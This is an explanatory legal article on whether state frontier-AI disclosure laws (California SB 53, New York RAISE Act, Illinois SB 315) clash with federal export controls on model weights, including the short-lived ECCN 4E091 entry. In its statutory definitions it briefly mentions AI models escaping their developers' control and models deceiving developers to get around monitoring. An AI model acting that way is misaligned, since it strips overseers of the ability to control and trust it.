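# State AI disclosure laws and federal export controls on model weights

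## What is the alleged conflict between state AI disclosure laws and export controls?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report safety information. Federal export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and know-how to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The alleged conflict is that a company obeying a state law could release something for which federal law requires a licence. Until recently there was little reason to worry about this, because the federal control list had no entry for AI model weights. In 2025 and again in 2026, the federal government temporarily extended its export rules to model weights and to two named models.

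### Weights, open and closed models, and safety evaluations

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on new data), which may remove safeguards the developer built in.

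A model is usually called open if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send questions and get answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis of an earlier California bill, says that outside researchers can inspect an open model, but so can people who want to alter it to make deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda. The analysis adds that a closed model is harder to misuse, but independent experts cannot look inside it. The public therefore depends heavily on what the developer of a closed model chooses, or is legally required, to disclose.

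Much of what a developer can disclose comes from safety evaluations. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or act in ways the developer cannot stop. The write-up may be one sentence reporting that the model stayed below a danger threshold, or hundreds of pages that include the test questions, the methods that got past the safeguards, and the answers the model then gave. The state laws call for documents somewhere in this range. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists published safety frameworks, reports on new models and notices of serious incidents as requirements of California's current law, SB 53. The list does not include handing over weights, so any export problem would lie in what the documents contain.

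### How export licensing works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the federal rules on exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the combination of item, destination and recipient.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from some listed exclusions. An item can be a physical good, software, or technology, which here means a kind of information. A covered item needs an export licence only if another part of the regulations requires one. The main tool for imposing licence requirements is the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a code called an Export Control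 Classification Number. Covered items that are not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, and most exports in that class need no licence.

The destination matters because the list ties each code to reasons for control that apply to some countries and not others. The recipient matters because BIS also restricts dealings with particular companies and with certain military and weapons-related users, sometimes even for ordinary items. An engineer who emails the production drawings of a listed machine to a customer abroad has exported technology, but whether she needed a licence depends on the machine's code, the customer's country and who the customer is. If she did need one, she had to apply to BIS before sending the drawings, unless a standing exception applied.

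Two features of the system matter more for reports than for machines. First, an export can happen within the United States. If the engineer shows the same drawings to a foreign colleague in the next office in San Francisco, the rules treat that as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Second, the EAR exclude already published information, the results of fundamental research, and the contents of published patent applications.

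A safety report breaks export law only if it contains information the EAR cover, that information is subject to a control that applies to the country or person receiving it, and the developer has no licence or exception. Describing AI information as "sensitive" does not establish most of these conditions.

### "Technology" and "technical data"

A report is information, so the dispute depends largely on how the EAR defines technology. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the definition. Technology is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing and repairing it. It can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, tables, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. The word "necessary" limits what qualifies, and BIS adds that information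 outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, with an exception for the separate rules on foreign boycotts.

People discussing AI and exports easily confuse "technology" with "technical data", which comes from a different body of law. "Technical data" is the term in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers for the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List. Someone who says that a safety report contains "technical data" is therefore implying that it concerns a defence article. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use the term "technology" and exclude items that the State Department exclusively controls. The January 2025 rule that first listed closed model weights was a Commerce Department rule under the EAR, so "technology" is the right word for controls of that kind.

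### The national-security objection to SB 1047

The worry about state laws and national security took shape in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. According to the Assembly committee's June analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down, and eventually pass outside audits. They would also have had to send the protocol to a new state office and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The State Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, and the opposition grew louder over the summer.

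OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter of 21 August, made the most direct case for federal control. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and made state offices responsible for enforcement. OpenAI argued that federal agencies had the expertise for such risks, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them thinner. The agencies it named included the Commerce Department's standards institute and AI Safety Institute, but not BIS. In his reply, Wiener cited the support of two former defence officials, John Shanahan and Andrew Weber, according to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024).

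Eight of California's Democrats in Congress also wanted the state to stand back, and wrote to the governor on 15 August. The passages of their letter in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) are mostly about immature science, and say that methods for measuring AI risk were "still in their infancy". Two of the eight wrote again four days later about jurisdiction. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but said the federal interest was substantial enough this time for the state to defer. But the same letter praised, as a gain for transparency, the public reporting requirements that the Assembly had just added, which are the part of the bill that most resembles today's disclosure laws.

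Business groups made the federal argument on more practical grounds. SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), a letter from a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce, and NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry, pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order. That order already required developers of the riskiest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) also objected to duplication.

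Others used "national security" to mean that America might lose its lead. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) said the bill would "weaken U.S. national security", and its reasons were about users turning to less safe foreign models and innovators losing their edge. International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) referred to America's global leadership, and an August letter from Lofgren alone, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), referred to competitiveness. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. These complaints have little to do with disclosure, since a bill that required no reports could have drawn them too.

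Only two of the letters came close to this question. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) warned that the bill did not protect the confidential material in developers' reports, so "competitors or bad actors" could get advanced technical information through a public-records request. The SIIA coalition letter argued that sensitive information would be safer in developers' files than in the state's. Both arguments are about leaks. They may have been good ones against the drafts then in circulation, though at least one version of the bill exempted both the safety protocol and the auditor's report from the public-records law, according to the California Legislature's summary. But a leak can help a rival, depending on how useful the information is and who reads it, without meeting the chain of legal conditions set out above for an unlicensed export.

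None of ten letters opposing SB 1047 from May to August 2024 said that complying with the bill would break export rules, and only two mentioned export controls. OpenAI wrote that the balance between open and closed models touches on "investment rules and export controls", which it said federal authorities handle best. That point concerns releasing models, not safety reports. Andreessen Horowitz cited the 1990s limits on exporting supercomputers, which today's smartphones would exceed, to show how quickly computing thresholds go out of date. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) offered no national-security argument. The debate also took place in hearings, newspapers and private lobbying, so someone may have made the export claim elsewhere, but on this evidence it was at best rare.

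Its absence is not very surprising. The control list had no entry for model weights in 2024, so a lawyer would have struggled to say which controlled item a safety report was about.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but not on national-security grounds. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in the technology's national-security implications, and acknowledged that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

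According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the compulsory audits. Publishing and reporting requirements, a side issue in 2024, became the core of the law. Even then, commentary on what developers might have to reveal could leave out exports entirely. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, examines the tension between SB 53 and secrecy in some detail but discusses only trade secrets and material under non-disclosure agreements.

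### Three ways the laws could collide

The export claim bundles together three different situations, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Suppose a developer posts a safety report on its website, and a passage in it explains how to build or operate something on the control list. Readers in every country can now see that passage. In this case the problem would be the content of a public document, and BIS would be the agency objecting to it. But the EAR exclude published information, and the developer has just published the passage. Does publishing it take it outside the rules, or does the developer need permission first?

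Under SB 53, developers give California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that such assessments are exempt from public-records requests. This should ease the concern, raised in 2024, that rivals would read the files, but it creates a new difficulty under export law. Because a confidential filing is unpublished, the exclusion for published information does not obviously apply. If the filing contained controlled technology and the official or outside expert who read it was a foreign national, the developer might have made a deemed export even though the filing stayed in Sacramento.

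In the third situation, a developer redacts part of a report or declines to file it for fear of exporting controlled technology, and the state decides that the omission breaks its own law. Under SB 53, the state attorney general can then seek up to $1 million per violation. Martinez describes the same bind for developers with non-disclosure agreements, who breach the contract if they redact too little and risk the penalty if they redact too much. In the other two situations, a public or confidential report can break export rules only if it contains controlled technology. Here, a developer can break state law by withholding material that export law never covered, simply because its lawyers were cautious.

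## What must AI developers disclose under state law, and to whom?

California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions and much of its wording, so a developer that has worked out its duties under SB 53 knows most of its duties in the other two states. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency about the most advanced models. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

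### Which developers and which risks

The thresholds are the same in all three states. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

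Most of the relevant duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short factual report about each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the main penalty clause in each of the three laws applies only to large developers.

The documents are mostly about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers can leave out risks from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. The assessments therefore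 focus on dangerous help that people could not easily get without the model, which is a reason to care how much of that help the documents reveal.

### What developers publish in California

A large developer must post a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to cover ten topics, including:

- how the developer sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous;
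- what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- how it handles incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

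These disclosures don't need much technical detail. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the legislature set no minimum length or technical standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could state in its framework that it tests for biological capabilities before release and holds a model back if it crosses a threshold, without disclosing the test questions.

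SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and a breach can bring a penalty. If a developer promises in its framework to publish its full test results, that otherwise voluntary practice becomes a legal duty, at least until the developer revises the framework and publishes its reasons.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must post no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must provide its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps the developers took to follow the framework.

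SB 53 does not define the "summaries" it requires developers to publish. Suppose a developer has tested a model on several hundred virology questions and had specialists mark the answers. It could publish a paragraph describing the test and reporting that the model stayed below the company's threshold. The statute does not clearly require a score, and it does not require the questions, the marking scheme or the model's answers. The developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to use any or publish their reports.

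A separate rule bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that reported a reassuring average but left out an alarming result could violate this rule.

Developers often publish far more than a summary. SB 53 lets them include the required information in a system card, the long report that many companies release alongside a new model, and encourages but does not require disclosures beyond the minimum. If a system card contained a detailed laboratory method that turned out to be controlled under export law, the developer would have a hard time blaming any conflict on SB 53, because a summary without the method would normally have been enough.

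### What goes only to California officials

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before release without triggering a transparency report, because "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing. These summaries may cover a company's most capable models, including ones the public has never heard of, but the developer keeps the full assessments.

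Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. An incident qualifies if someone dies or is hurt after a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A theft of weights that injures nobody is not reportable by itself. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

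The report can be brief. The state's form covers the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Explaining why a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe might require some technical detail about what the model did, but probably not instructions for reproducing the behavior.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be the Office of Emergency Services. The law does not specify what the notice should contain. If a model had just helped someone make a pathogen, a health agency might reasonably want detailed information about how the model helped.

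California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider risks to national security, among other things. The clause allowing this does not mention the summaries about internal use. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services also produces an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

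Employees can also give the state information. A developer may not prevent staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from giving information to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. An employee might provide raw test logs where the company would have filed a two-page summary. This rule protects the employee's choice to disclose without requiring the company to disclose anything.

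Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. Covered employees can separately sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### New York's additions

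Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that prohibition. It is largely the same as SB 53, but disclosures go to a different recipient and some terms are tighter.

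Disclosures under New York's RAISE Act go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. By mid-November, it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

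New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten framework topics, a phrase California's statute lacks. That phrase could support a demand for longer and more specific frameworks, though it is hard to tell how much longer until New York tries to enforce it. New York's transparency report has the same contents as California's, including the summaries.

Developers have less time to report incidents, with a deadline of 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same. Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries about internal use, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

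New York's office has more freedom than California's to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". It may consider national security when sharing them, whereas California officials are required to. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If New York adopted this proposal, a summary filed with one office could reach officials in many states.

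Finally, large developers must file a statement of who they are, where their offices are, who owns them and whom the state should contact. Privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This information has no obvious bearing on export controls. A developer that does not file the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For violations of the safety document requirements, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

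### Illinois and the independent audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the same transparency report as California but makes large developers provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline and the same maximum penalties. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and quarterly summaries go to the agency. Large developers must also file an ownership statement every year. Illinois does not require them to have a framework until 1 January 2028, but this delay will make little practical difference to companies that already publish one for California.

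Illinois also requires an annual audit starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit has no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but need not test whether the model is safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a safety audit of frontier models, which is broader than the auditor's legal task.

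To do this, the auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This access is much broader than any state official's. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The public would learn, for instance, that the auditor had compared the test records with the company's framework, but would not necessarily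 see the records.

| Document | Who receives it | Required detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Public | Description of policies and methods on ten topics; "in detail" in New York | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report, all frontier developers | Public | Seven basic facts about the developer and model | By the day of deployment |
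| Transparency report, large developers' additions | Public | Summaries of risk assessments, results and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of deployment |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | State office or agency | Summary | Every three months, or another permitted schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | State office or agency; also the attorney general in Illinois | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
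| Notice of imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Not specified | 24 hours |
| Audit materials, Illinois only | Independent auditor | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Yearly from 2028 |
| Audit report, Illinois only | Public, agency and attorney general | Findings and methods, with redactions; the public also gets a high-level summary | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
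| Ownership statement, New York and Illinois | State office or agency | Names, addresses, major owners and contacts | Renewed every two years in New York and yearly in Illinois |

### What SB 1047 would have required

The vetoed California bill would have required more technical detail. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to publish a redacted safety and security protocol and give the attorney general the unredacted one on request. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed it. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026, with a redacted report published and the full one given to the attorney general on request.

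SB 1047 would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. No current state law has a similar requirement. Replication might require the actual questions, the tools the model could use and the prompts that got past its safeguards, which are the parts of an evaluation most likely to teach a reader something dangerous. But the bill would not have required developers to publish these records or file them with the state. An auditor could have seen them if the audit required it.

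The bill would also have required developers to send the attorney general an annual compliance statement and 72-hour incident reports. The statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, would have assessed the nature and magnitude of the harms a model might cause. The incident reports would have covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, so the bill would have required reports in cases where SB 53 does not.

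Some penalties were also far larger. A violation that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety, could have cost up to 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the publishing duties and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

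### Weights, source code and training recipes

None of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 requires a developer to give model weights, source code or a training recipe to the public or to a state official. SB 1047 would not have required it either. The three laws in force or about to take effect mention weights when they define the term, list the security practices that a framework must describe, and define a critical safety incident. A developer therefore has to explain how it guards its weights and may have to report their theft. A transparency report does not have to include the model's architecture, parameter count or training methods.

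A California law other than SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a training recipe. According to the legislative counsel's digest at the start of SB 53, existing law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used in training. That documentation could reveal part of how a company built a model, but the requirement does not extend to code or weights.

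The Illinois audit is less clear-cut, because "all materials reasonably necessary" has no list of exceptions. An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised might need raw results. One checking the security of model weights might need access logs and a description of the storage system. Neither seems likely to need a copy of the weights, since the audit concerns compliance with the act and does not require the auditor to run the model. An auditor could more plausibly ask to inspect source code if, for example, a framework promised that particular software would block dangerous requests.

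New York's office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and filing frameworks with the office. Spangler reports that the governor has already raised the possibility of requiring further safeguards such as a "kill switch". However, a kill switch would be a control on the model, and a state could require one without asking to see the model's weights.

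## Are AI model weights under export control?

The federal control list has no entry for AI model weights. It had one, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 until November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. The entry still matters to the argument over state disclosure laws because it shows that BIS wanted to keep the weights of closed models from leaving the country. BIS did not list documents about the models.

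### Why BIS singled out the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, created the entry. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office. Most of it limited how many advanced chips other countries could buy. Controlling weights closed a gap, since a country without enough chips to train a powerful model could otherwise obtain one already trained.

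BIS thought a model's weights were more important to protect than its design. It wrote that basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or at least much easier to reverse engineer than a new set of weights is to train. Training the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A rival who copies the architecture but has no trained weights gets meaningless outputs. Because weights are a file, BIS thought even one diversion would be hard to contain. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation gaining permanent access to everything a model can do.

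### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. California, New York and Illinois set almost the same threshold for frontier models, more than 10^26 operations, so the federal control would usually have covered the weights of a closed model that counts as a frontier model under state law.

BIS used computing power as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It left out smaller models because it thought controlling them would achieve little, since companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

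The rule also explained how to count operations. In its simplest example, each piece of training data takes six operations per parameter: two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. If we apply that formula to a whole model, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and curating the data does not.

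Developers can also train a new model on text written by an existing one. Without a special rule, a company could have used a lot of computing power to train a large model, trained a small one on its outputs, and exported the small one freely. BIS therefore added a 10% test. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

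Suppose a company had trained a large closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then a small one with 2 × 10^25, using a quarter of the small model's operations to train it on the large model's unpublished outputs. Under this rule, the small model would have counted as at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so its weights could have been on the list even though the large model's were not.

### Who needed a licence

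The licence requirement applied to every country, but BIS favoured companies headquartered in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland, Israel and India were not among them.

Companies based in the favoured places could usually receive weights without a licence under an exception. They had to store the weights in a facility that met certain BIS security requirements and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies based anywhere else needed a licence, and BIS would review their applications with a presumption of denial.

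An American developer could therefore have copied its weights to its own secure servers in Ireland or Brazil without asking BIS. To give the same weights to a Brazilian company, it would have needed a licence that BIS would probably have refused, even if the company kept its servers in London.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also made an exception to the new licence requirement for deemed exports to foreign nationals working in the United States as permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured places. A laboratory in San Francisco, for example, could have let a permanent employee from India work with its weights without a licence.

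None of this stopped people abroad from sending questions to closed American models through an app or an API. This fits BIS's long-standing position on software, which Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes. In BIS's view, a company that lets foreigners use software on an American server has not exported it, provided they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

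BIS warned cloud companies because a customer could train a model on American servers and then take the weights abroad. If a provider helped train a listed model for a company based outside the favoured places, BIS wanted the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider was to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

### Weights trained outside the United States

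BIS also wanted to control models that foreign companies trained abroad, so it used a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain things made abroad with American technology or equipment. The rule for weights applied when someone outside the United States trained a listed model on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. It could apply even if both the developer and the chip manufacturer were foreign.

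This control would have covered many models, because BIS thought that training above the threshold was impossible without advanced chips and had found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology.

If a French company had trained such a model in Paris and wanted to send the weights to an Indian customer, it would have needed a US licence, even though neither company was American and the file never passed through the United States. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. The company could have sent the weights to a German customer under the exception if the customer stored them securely. Fine-tuning the model on unlisted hardware first would not have taken the weights outside the rule.

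### Open models and models built on them

Published weights were exempt, in line with the EAR's general exclusion for published technology. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open models, for example to small companies and independent safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now, and said the government would keep monitoring the issue.

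BIS also exempted some closed models, because it saw little point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The threshold was the number of training operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. For example, if the threshold was 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. The threshold would have risen as open models improved. Exporters could rely on official guidance to decide whether a model qualified, or ask BIS to classify it.

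A third exemption covered companies that took an open model, trained it further and kept the result private. Law firms report different limits on the further training. Some give 10^25 operations or 10%, and others give 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%.

The regulation supports the larger figures. A company could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher, before its version lost the exemption. The explanatory part of the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but exporters would have had to follow the list entry. The 10% figure in the entry is for a separate test, which covers data written by other models, and this may have caused the confusion.

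Suppose the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a company trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 2.4 × 10^26, and the limit on extra training is a quarter of that, or 6 × 10^25, so the company can export its closed version without a licence. If it had used 8 × 10^25 extra operations, it would have exceeded the limit, which would then have been 7 × 10^25. Under the 10% version, the limit in the first case would have been 2.4 × 10^25, so the 4 × 10^25 extra operations would have exceeded it.

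This calculation treats the 25% as a share of all the operations that went into the model, including the additional training. The regulation isn't clear about this, because it refers to the operations "defined in Note 2" and the entry has both a technical note 2, which defines operations in general, and an ordinary note 2, which sets the benchmark based on the best open model. If BIS meant 25% of the benchmark, the limit in the example would be roughly 5 × 10^25, but both answers would stay the same.

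BIS may well have meant the benchmark, because if the 25% is a share of all the model's operations, the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 never makes a difference. That figure is a quarter of 10^26, and models below 10^26 were not on the list. But since BIS never enforced the rule, nobody had to settle the point.

### Did the entry cover information about weights?

The entry controlled only "parameters", which BIS defined as "any value learned during training", such as network weights and biases. A model's parameter count, architecture, test scores and descriptions of its safeguards are not values learned in training, so the entry did not cover them.

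The letter in an ECCN shows what type of item the entry covers: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. BIS put model weights under E, in ECCN 4E091, so the EAR treated the weights themselves as "technology". The entry did not cover know-how about building AI models, although the word "technology" could reasonably be read that way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also have controlled the know-how for making model weights. The Commerce Control List often has one entry for a product and another for the information needed to make it, as it does for advanced chips, but BIS created no such companion entry for weights. The closest existing one, ECCN 4E001, covers technology for developing, producing or using certain listed computers and software. It refers to items in the A and D groups, so it did not extend to weights, which are in the E group.

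ECCN 4E091 required a licence only for model weights, so a transparency report that explained how a developer had trained and tested its model would not have needed one under this entry. A detailed training recipe that nobody has published may still meet the EAR's definition of technology.

The entry set no minimum quantity, so under a literal reading, a report that printed even part of a closed model's weights would have contained listed material. No state disclosure law requires a report to include any weights.

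A report could still fall under a different entry because of its subject. ECCN 4E001, for instance, also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. Whether a passage in a safety report needs a licence for that reason depends on what it explains about hacking, not on the status of the model's weights.

### When the entry ended

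According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission of the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the department said that a formal notice and a replacement rule would follow. Lawyers and commentators often say that BIS rescinded the rule that May, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's alert from that month, does, though the process had only started.

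The rule had taken effect in January, and although officials were told not to enforce it, its text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about whether parts of the rule that reflected earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and confirms that BIS never enforced those regulations.

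Morrison Foerster report that the new BIS rule removes "most" of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091. BIS kept some parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but neither of these controls weights. The separate foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items "specified in ECCN 4E091", so without that entry it no longer applies to anything.

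The dates show how little the federal entry and the state laws overlapped:

| Period | ECCN 4E091 | State disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | On the list, but companies did not yet have to comply | None in effect |
| 15 May to 31 December 2025 | On the list, but BIS was not enforcing it | None in effect |
| 1 January to 18 November 2026 | On the list, but BIS was not enforcing it | California's SB 53 |
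| From 19 November 2026 | Removed | SB 53, joined by the New York and Illinois laws on 1 January 2027 |

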